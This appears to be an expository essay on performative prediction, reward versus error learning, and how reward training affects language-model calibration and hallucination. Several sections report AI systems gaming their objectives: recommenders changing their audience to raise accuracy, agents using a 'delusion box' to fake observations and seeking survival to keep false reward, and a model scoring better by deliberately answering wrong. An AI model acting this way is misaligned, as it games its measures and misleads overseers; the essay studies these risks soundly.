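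One of the trading markets settled at a price of about 40, far below the fundamental value. At a steady price of 40, each unit returns 40 + 3.3 − 42 = 1.3, so everyone should have bought about 0.2 units, which would have pushed the price up, but average purchases stayed close to zero. Bao and colleagues suggest that some participants forgot about the dividend or were too pessimistic. Participants also had little reason to notice, because the best trade would have earned them only about 6 points a round on top of the 800 they already received. As in the diagnosis task, choices near the best one earned almost as much.

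The forecasting version also had bubbles, and none of the three versions reliably brought prices to 66. Paying participants for accurate forecasts did not fix this because the price rises with the average forecast. If all six participants predict 80, the price will be about 79.3, and each will earn 1,288 of a possible 1,300 points. Losses could not force bad traders out either, as they might in a market where traders can run out of money, because everyone could hold up to five units regardless of past results.

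The difference between the versions also partly reflects who did the trading, since a program traded perfectly on behalf of the forecasters. It depends on the type of market too. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher forecasts led to lower prices, as they do when farmers who expect a high price grow more. Prices in all of those markets converged to the fundamental value, and the versions differed only in how quickly this happened.

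### When an error is small enough to ignore

*Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (Pei, 2025) used 41,490 predictions by 801 participants, in 18 experiments like the forecasting version, to test how people learn from forecast errors. A forecaster can learn at a constant speed by moving her forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards each outcome, or she can also adjust the fraction. She should raise it if she guesses too low twice in a row, because she is learning too slowly, and lower it if she guesses too low and then too high, because she has overreacted.

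Pei compares these two rules with a third, under which people adjust the fraction only when an error is larger than they expected. After a smaller error, they still move their forecasts towards the outcome but leave the fraction unchanged. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people look for good enough results rather than the best possible ones. The third rule explained the data better than the other two in all 18 experiments.

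Small errors also cost very little in such experiments. In Bao and colleagues' forecasting version, an error of 1 loses about 27 of 1,300 points, worth less than one euro cent. Pei similarly argues that the mental effort of removing a small error may outweigh the reward. Weighing effort against reward can therefore limit how much accuracy people seek.

Professional forecasters did not follow the third rule. When Pei repeated the test on a survey of their economic forecasts, they seemed to reduce even small errors for a third of the 21 variables. For 10 of the variables, they reacted in the opposite way to what the rule predicts, perhaps because they used more sophisticated methods. Pei attributes the contrast with students to the difficulty of the students' task, which was to make 50 unfamiliar forecasts within two hours. But the professionals also forecast different things, had computers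 to help them and weren't paid for accuracy, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

### Separate signals or separate systems?

People may behave differently when they learn from errors than when they learn from rewards, even if the brain uses a single learning system for both. In the skewed-shift experiment, someone who learns only whether she hit the target cannot calculate her average error, so a single system could arrive at a different aim because it has different information. The results from people who got both kinds of feedback are more informative, because these people had the information they needed to earn more and did not use it. But a single system that gave much more weight to error than to money would produce the same behavior.

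Evidence from brain disorders supports separate systems more strongly. According to *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, many studies have found that people with cerebellar damage have trouble learning from errors, both when reaching and when walking on a treadmill whose two belts move at different speeds. They can still learn from success and failure, although their unsteady movements make this harder. People with Parkinson's disease, which affects a different region, the basal ganglia, explore less. *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait* attributes this to a reduced ability to use random variation in their movements to update their aim.

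The same work shows that the two processes affect each other. Rewards increased how much people varied their movements in ways that made no difference to success, while errors reduced this variation. People who received both varied their movements a moderate amount. So rewards can influence behaviour even when people can see their errors, though in Cashaback and colleagues' task they had no detectable effect on the average aim.

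People's learning also doesn't divide neatly into an automatic system that corrects prediction errors and a deliberate one that pursues the goal. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* concludes that missing the target drives both systems, so they compete to correct the same error. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* does support such a division, in which deliberate processes work towards the goal and automatic ones make sure the body carries out the chosen movement properly.

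The automatic part may have more than one component. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* describes an experiment designed to isolate another process, which affects where people choose to aim without their being aware of it. The experiment delayed feedback by 1.5 seconds, which almost eliminates the usual automatic correction, and increased the rotation by only half a degree at a time to make deliberate aiming difficult.

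It is also hard to give people errors without rewards. *Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task via gradual perturbations* builds on earlier billiards work by the same researchers, which found that correcting a large error is rewarding in itself, so players learn from reward even if nobody provides any. In the new study, 32 people played on a real table while virtual reality gradually rotated the cue ball's apparent path, which kept the errors small. Each person learned the rotation once from errors alone and once from rewards alone. Their exploration after failed shots differed between the two sessions, as did a brain rhythm recorded over the motor cortex. The result suggests that the two kinds of learning can be separated outside simple laboratory tasks, but a difference in brain activity could also come from one system working with different information.

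## What happens when a predictor can influence what it predicts?

Suppose a news site scores its recommendation program by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The program can raise its score by learning more about its users or by changing the site's audience, for example by recommending articles that drive away the readers whose tastes are hardest to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the second method a form of cheating, because the program changes the task instead of solving it as its designers intended.

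A score that depends only on forecasts and outcomes can't distinguish predicting an outcome from influencing it. The guarantees that link accuracy to good decisions assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes. When they do, a forecast may be accurate only because making it changed the outcome.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They define two ways in which a model can be the best one available:

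- stable: no other model has a lower loss on the data that the current model brings about
- optimal: no other model has a lower loss on the data that *it* would bring about

Suppose the chance that a certain kind of applicant defaults is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the bank's forecast. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0.5, 70% of these applicants default. It retrains its model and forecasts 0.70, but the higher forecast leads it to charge more interest, which raises the default rate to 74%. The next forecasts are 0.74 and 0.748, and they settle at the stable forecast of 0.75, which exactly matches the resulting default rate.

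If the forecast is p and the true chance is p*, the expected Brier score is p*(1 − p*) + (p − p*)². The first term is the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster faces, and the second is the forecaster's own error. The stable forecast has no error and scores 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If the bank forecasts 0.833 instead, the default rate rises to 76.7%. This forecast is too high, but its score of 0.179 + 0.004 = 0.183 is lower, and therefore better, because the extra defaults it causes make the outcomes slightly easier to predict.

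Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under these conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. Without them, retraining may never converge.

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make predictions. Partly for this reason, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine whether a better scoring rule could remove the incentive to exaggerate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, they prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails to do this in some cases, even when only one forecast would be self-confirming. Under fairly general assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming.

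In the loan example, if the bank raises its forecast from 0.75 to 0.76, the default rate rises to 75.2%. The error adds only 0.008², or 0.00006, to the Brier score, while the fall in uncertainty subtracts 0.001. The penalty for a small exaggeration is proportional to its square, but the gain from influencing the outcome is roughly proportional to the exaggeration, so some exaggeration almost always improves the score.

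In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no events, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-confirming one, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that such rules are impossible for events with more than two outcomes.

### An accurate forecast of a bank run

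A forecast can be perfectly accurate and still do great harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run depends on the forecast p:

chance of a run = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these three forecasts are self-confirming. The table shows the formula's results for these forecasts and two others.

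| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 are both exactly right and have the same expected Brier and log scores, but the 0.90 forecast makes a bank run nine times as likely. A newspaper gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement raises the chance of a run to nearly 95%, so it overstates the danger only slightly.

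A newspaper that just moves its forecast towards the observed frequency will not reach 1.00, but it may still do harm. Its forecasts settle at 0.90 if they start above 0.60, and at 0.10 if they start below. Afterwards, the newspaper's records will show that its forecasts are calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal from the data it brings about. A newspaper that had settled at 0.90 would have to publish a forecast of 0.10, or study how readers respond to forecasts, to discover that 0.10 would also have been right.

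### Medical predictions that come true through treatment

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but now wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It trains a model on past patients to predict who will live for another six months, and then treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

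Their example has no figures, so suppose the two groups are equally large and that, with radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, 60% and 20% do. Doctors often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

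| | Forecasts (slow, fast) | Survival (slow, fast) | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital uses the model | 0.6, 0.4 | 60%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| After it uses the model | 0.6, 0.4 | 60%, 20% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| After it retrains the model | 0.6, 0.2 | 60%, 20% | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, and both measures of accuracy improve. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has widened the gap between them.

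A calibration check would reveal a change, since only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive. If the hospital then retrains the model, as many experts recommend, the new forecasts are calibrated, but the treatment policy stays the same and the harm continues. The retrained model is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the original data and after doctors start using it, it can't have affected patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to the patients who receive it. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, though it could still help a patient plan her remaining time.

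A model's accuracy can fall because its predictions are being put to good use. Suppose doctors start giving a new heart drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, these patients have fewer heart attacks and their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, so the model's AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

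These theorems cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. In simulations reported in the paper's 2023 preprint, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even when the treatment was beneficial on average. The researchers recommend models that predict what would happen with and without treatment. To test whether a model helps patients, they recommend a trial that gives it to only some caregivers, chosen at random.

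Doctors who act on a prediction may also lose the chance to learn that it was wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors predict that a patient will die and withdraw life support, and she would have died anyway, their prediction was right, but her death is not evidence for it.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The treatment might later improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records wouldn't show it because none of them would have received it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced,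 and learning from patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor forecast.

### When training favours self-fulfilling predictions

In the examples so far, people acted on forecasts and nobody intended the harm. AI researchers have also asked whether a program could learn to choose predictions for their effects. Abram Demski raised the question in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a powerful prediction program.

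John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a program would not make self-fulfilling predictions by default. He compared it with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. If she publishes this, investors may sell and prove her wrong, so she takes the extra step of looking for a prediction that will still be true after people read it. An ordinary learning program only looks for patterns in its data, and it treats data about itself like any other data, so it does not take that step.

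Lukas Finnveden answered in the comments that this depends on how the program learns. If it trains on a fixed collection of past situations and outcomes, its predictions can't affect the outcomes, so training can't reward influence. But suppose the program predicts future events, people see the predictions, and training then compares them with what happened. Versions of the program whose predictions come true will have lower error, so training will tend to keep them. Maxwell accepted that this could happen but said it was closer to reinforcement learning than to the supervised learning he had in mind.

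The forecasts a program learns to make also depend on how training adjusts it. Finnveden notes that the usual method, gradient descent, calculates each adjustment as if the data were fixed. In the bank-run example, gradient descent would move the forecast towards the current chance of a run and stop at 0.10 or 0.90. A method that tried random changes and kept whichever scored best would favour announcing that a run is certain.

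Self-fulfilling predictions can also take over when nothing selects for them. Vanessa Kosoy describes a program that announces either A or B each round. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The program's model leaves out this influence and treats A as having a fixed, unknown probability. The program estimates this probability by Bayes' rule and announces A with that probability.

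Suppose the program starts by announcing A half the time. A then happens in 49.5% of rounds, so the estimate drifts down, the program announces A less often, and A happens less often still. Kosoy sketches a proof that the program ends up announcing B essentially every time. This can happen even if B is a disaster, because the process doesn't depend on which outcome is better.

Demski gives a more familiar case, in which a user often asks the program what she is going to do and then does it. The program learns which predictions she follows, and her behaviour becomes steadily more regular. Their interaction leads to self-fulfilling predictions even though no part of the program searches for them.

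### Learners that ignore the future

One proposed safeguard is to make a learner short-sighted. If its score depends only on the present case, it has no incentive to make later cases easier, especially if doing so would lower its present score.

Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether this works in practice. A program predicts two random quantities, each with an average of 0, so the most accurate forecast for both is 0. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round. If the other quantity normally has a variance of 1, a forecast just above 0.5 raises the program's expected squared error by about 0.25 on this round but lowers it by 1 on the next.

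Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent passed the test by forecasting 0. Many programs failed once the researchers added a second level of training, which ran several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each program still learned only from its current errors, but the second level compared programs after many rounds, which favored those that had reduced the later variation. In another test, Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, sometimes failed without a second level, even though the researchers had set it to maximize only immediate reward.

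They also simulated a news recommender in which recommendations could change users' interests and drive users away. The second level of training made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further. They tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that no program would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The experiments show that training can reveal an incentive that the designers believed they had removed. However, the experiments were deliberately simple and do not show how often this happens in real recommenders.

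Short-sightedness also addresses only influence over later cases. The newspaper's forecast affects the event it is scored on, so even a newspaper that cared only about today's forecast would get its best score by forecasting a run with certainty.

### Agents that can alter their own observations

An agent may find it easier to change what it observes than to change the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and its environment and that the agent can program to replace its observations. The paper considers four ideal agents with unlimited computing power and different aims.

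| The agent seeks | What it tries to maximise | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Total reward received | Yes, to set its reward signal to the maximum |
| A goal | The chance of soon observing that it has reached the goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Correct predictions | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations simple and repetitive |
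| Knowledge | The number of theories about its environment that it can rule out | No, because the box's output can't rule out theories about the world outside |

Let P be the probability the reward seeker gives to a working box existing, and let r be the average reward it would get without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least P, while not using it brings at most Pr + (1 − P), the value if the agent would get the full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5.

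The prediction seeker might program the box to show a blank screen forever and then predict a blank screen every time. Its predictions would be perfectly accurate, but they would no longer be about the world. High accuracy is evidence that an agent knows its environment only if the environment determines what the agent observes. The reward seeker needs to replace only its reward signal, so it can keep observing the world.

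This difference matters when the environment can damage the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argue that the reward seeker then behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive, so that it can keep receiving its false reward. The prediction seeker also needs to survive, but it can't watch for threats without seeing things it may fail to predict.

They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. Orseau proves in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that, for certain time horizons, such an agent eventually explores its world optimally. But most of the claims about the delusion box are informal arguments, and the case for the knowledge seeker is only that it doesn't deceive itself. It might still take apart things people need in order to learn how they work.

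In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its observations. An agent that cared about people's health, for example, would gain nothing from a box that showed it healthy people, because its model would predict that the real people were no better off. Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures, such as that of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and could shoot herself.

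### Preferences as predictions

A theory in neuroscience treats the pursuit of accurate predictions as the basis of all behaviour. According to active inference, developed by Karl Friston, living things act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability that the creature's model gave it, so it is the log score with the sign reversed. A creature can lower its surprise by revising its model or by acting so that its observations fit the model. (The theory strictly concerns free energy, an upper limit on surprise that is easier to calculate.)

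Critics objected that a creature that aims to minimize surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Animals have evolved to expect food and warmth, so one starving in a dark room would find its situation very surprising.

This reply turns preferences into expectations by giving each outcome a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the outcome's utility. Suppose being fed is worth 2 to an animal and being hungry is worth 0. Their probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12, which give surprises of 0.13 and 2.13. The surprises differ by 2, just as the utilities do. The conversion works for any finite list of outcomes with finite utilities, so the fact that it works is no evidence that preferences really are predictions.

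The expectation of 0.88 also can't be a forecast in the usual sense. Suppose that in a famine the animal finds food on only one day in ten. A good forecaster would lower her estimate to 0.1. An animal that did the same would no longer find hunger surprising and would lose its reason to look for food. The expectation has to stay at 0.88 despite the evidence, much as a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that setting when the room is at 15. The five-degree difference is a reason to turn on the heating and doesn't make the setting inaccurate.

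In practice, models of active inference use two sets of probabilities, one for what the animal predicts will follow from each plan and one for what it prefers. They rank plans partly by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from the preferred ones, and a smaller divergence is better. If the animal's chance of being fed is 0.05 in the dark room and 0.70 by foraging, the divergences are 1.83 and 0.12, so it forages. The rest of the ranking depends on how ambiguous the resulting observations would be.

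The predictions for each plan should be accurate, and evidence can correct them. The preferred probabilities serve as utility and are neither true nor false, even if they are called expectations. Active inference therefore measures accuracy and utility in the same units but doesn't derive one from the other. The sum of the errors against both sets of probabilities would no longer measure how true the predictions are, because an animal could have a large error merely by being hungry.

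The divergence also differs slightly from ordinary utility. It is zero when the animal is fed 88% of the time and 0.13 when it is always fed, so by this measure alone the animal should sometimes go unfed. This difference almost disappears when preferences are strong. If being fed were worth 10 instead of 2, the preferred chance of being fed would be above 0.9999.

### Prediction error as a reward

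Some designers do the opposite and reward a program for its prediction errors. A program that earns rewards only for rare successes may never find one by chance. Designers can make it curious by also rewarding it for reaching situations that it predicts badly, so that it explores them.

In a hypothetical case, such a program can visit a dark room, a television showing static, or a puzzle whose behaviour it can learn. The random static attracts the program, but the dark room does not. One visit to the puzzle reduces its prediction error there by a tenth.

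| Place | Error before the visit | Error after the visit | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

A program rewarded for its prediction error watches static forever, because it never learns to predict static. The remedy in the last column is to reward learning progress, or how much the error falls. The program then works on the puzzle and moves on when it has nothing more to learn. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, traces this idea to 2007 work by Oudeyer and colleagues. He notes that the main difficulty is measuring progress, since errors in predicting images or sounds can vary so much by chance that improvement is hard to detect.

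Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker may also be drawn to static. It assumes that a fixed program produces everything it sees, so each unpredictable flicker rules out more of the possible programs.

Gershman uses prediction errors to explain where goals come from. His agent chooses its own goals, and reaching a goal earns a reward of 1. It prefers goals that it expects to produce positive reward prediction errors, meaning that things go better than it had estimated. When the errors along the way to a goal are added up, with later ones discounted, the intermediate estimates cancel. What remains is:

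expected prediction error = true value of pursuing the goal − the agent's current estimate of that value

Suppose one goal is easy, and its true value and the agent's estimate are both 0.9. Another is impossible, and both numbers are 0. A third has a true value of 0.6, but the agent estimates it at 0.2. The expected errors are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the agent pursues the third goal. Once it has learned how to reach that goal, its estimate rises to 0.6 and it looks for something new. Because the errors keep their sign, the agent avoids unpleasant surprises, which would attract an agent that rewarded errors of either sign.

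Gershman connects this to several findings about people and animals. Pigeons preferred an option that delivered food half the time to one that always did, as long as coloured lights showed in advance whether food was coming. He suggests that they underestimated the value of the food, so the good news was a pleasant surprise. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests, which fits the theory because a test would probably bring an unpleasant surprise. The theory explains both cases only if the pigeons are too pessimistic and the people too optimistic. The pigeons' pessimism is a hypothesis, supported indirectly by the finding that their preference is strongest when the food comes long after the light.

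The proposal is not yet a working program. It also faces a difficulty, because an agent whose best estimate of the third goal's value is 0.2 has no reason to expect the value to be higher. To choose that goal, the agent needs a second estimate of where its first estimates are too low, and that estimate may also be wrong.

Gershman argues that his agent would gain little from deceiving itself. If it treated every state as rewarding, nothing would be better than expected. It could get more pleasant surprises by learning slowly, but it would then earn less reward. The argument about slow learning works only if poor estimates lead to poor choices. An agent that underestimated the value of every goal by 0.3 would still rank the goals correctly and be pleasantly surprised each time, so it would have a reason not to correct its estimates.

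## What does training on reward do to a language model's accuracy?

Language models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training improves the log score of these predictions, so the feedback is error-based. In the second stage, the model writes whole answers, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check that the answer is right.

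Researchers in this field use "accuracy" to mean the share of questions a model answers correctly. Training on reward usually raises that share, but it can make the model's probabilities less accurate.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the effect on an early model. The second stage made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable on a set of multiple-choice questions, raising its expected calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074. This measure groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap is 0.2. The second stage also made GPT-4 much better at a test of common misconceptions.

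### Why next-word prediction favours calibration

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a large group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would improve its average log score from −0.696 to −0.673. If such a simple change would still improve the score, training has not yet maximized it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument precise for one kind of change, which scales all probabilities above a cut-off up or down together. The paper shows that the calibration error at the cut-off equals the rate at which a small rescaling would alter the log loss. At a minimum of the loss, both are zero.

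A model that predicts words well may not have the right confidence in its answers, because it can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. If seven answers out of ten mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. By this measure, pretrained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

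Their explanation is that a model can correct its overconfidence during pretraining if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They have proved only parts of this argument. They used it to predict, correctly, that calibration would fail when models reason at length before answering, since a model can't easily foresee which answer its reasoning will lead to.

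### Why a reward for right answers does not

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B. Given what the model has learned, A has a 0.6 chance of being right and B has a 0.4 chance. The model gets its best expected log score by assigning them those same probabilities.

Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time, answer B is right the other 40%, and the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability a, its expected reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a. Answering A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while always answering A earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes a towards 1. If we then read the model's probabilities as forecasts, it will seem nearly certain of an answer that is right 60% of the time.

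During pretraining, a language model's probabilities are forecasts of the next word. Training on reward turns them into a policy for choosing what to write, so the model can become less accurate at prediction without necessarily having forgotten anything. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that training for expected reward can leave a model with much of its probability on a single output.

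*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) claims that every optimal model puts all its probability on one response, but its proof shows only that at least one optimal model does. If several responses are correct, a model that divides its probability among them gets just as much reward.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words, and by asking it to state its confidence as a number. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The last column is the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one.

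| Measure of confidence | Stage | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Word probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated number | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The calibration error fell because the model got more answers right. A model that always claims certainty has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so it can lower this error just by getting better at mathematics. But as measured by AUC, the model's stated confidence after training was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

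Ma and colleagues emphasise another measure, which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds the share of right answers. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for word probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated numbers. Under the paper's formula, it can't be larger than the ordinary calibration error, but 0.362 is larger than the ordinary error of 0.248. They must have calculated it differently, so these figures are weaker evidence.

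Tests on unfamiliar tasks avoid the difficulty, because the share of right answers may hardly change on them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on one set of factual questions and tested it on six others. With a reward for right answers alone, its share of right answers on the other six went from 53.3% to 53.9%, and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

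Training on example answers again uses the log loss. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that it left models much better calibrated than training on reward did, even on unfamiliar data, though training on reward led to more right answers. The paper suggests that the original model never produces answers with a wide range of confidence levels, so reinforcement learning has no well-calibrated answers to reinforce. But a reward for correctness alone would not favour well-calibrated answers even if the model produced them.

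The effect has therefore persisted in open models since GPT-4. Most of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results don't show how large the effect is in those systems.

### When errors cost nothing, guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues use the two stages to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

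Some of these errors begin in pretraining. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. For facts that follow no pattern, the later paper ties the error rate to the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

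A model can avoid such errors by writing "I don't know". Most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". When a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.3 points if it guesses and 0 if it writes "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined were scored this way, and developers compete for high scores on them.

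Guessing stops paying if errors cost enough. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. In general, if the model's confidence is p and an error costs k, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p)k

This is positive when k is less than p/(1 − p). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should therefore be t/(1 − t). This gives 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

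Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the confidence threshold in their instructions. One model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above that threshold. Without a stated threshold, a model's balance between errors and omissions will suit some penalties better than others.

The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains their confident tone less well. A grader who looks only at the answer gives the same point for "30 September" and for "probably 30 September, but I'm only 30% sure". As long as the model commits to an answer, this scoring neither rewards false confidence nor corrects it.

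### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer. With C equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = C − (q − C)²

The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. They prove that, for any answer, the model earns the most on average by stating the true chance that the answer is right. If that chance is p, the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so among answers with correctly stated chances, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average.

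The second part of the theorem is needed because the model controls whether its own answer is right. It could improve its forecasts by changing the outcome, like the newspaper that could make a bank run more predictable. For example, it could give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0. The table compares this strategy with an honest attempt at a question where the model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right.

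| Reward | Honest attempt, confidence 0.3 | Deliberate error, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 0.09 | 0 |

With the log score, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The theorem therefore doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule, but holds for bounded ones if the reward for correctness is large enough.

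Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | Before | Correctness reward | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
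| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other tests: right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: right answers | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics: calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other tests: right answers | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Five other tests: calibration error | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

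On the tasks used in training, the Brier term greatly improved calibration while reducing the number of right answers only slightly. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error was still 0.21 or more, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 1.

The new training also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, but this seems to explain little of the improvement. Asking the ordinary reward-trained model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term still had an error of only 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

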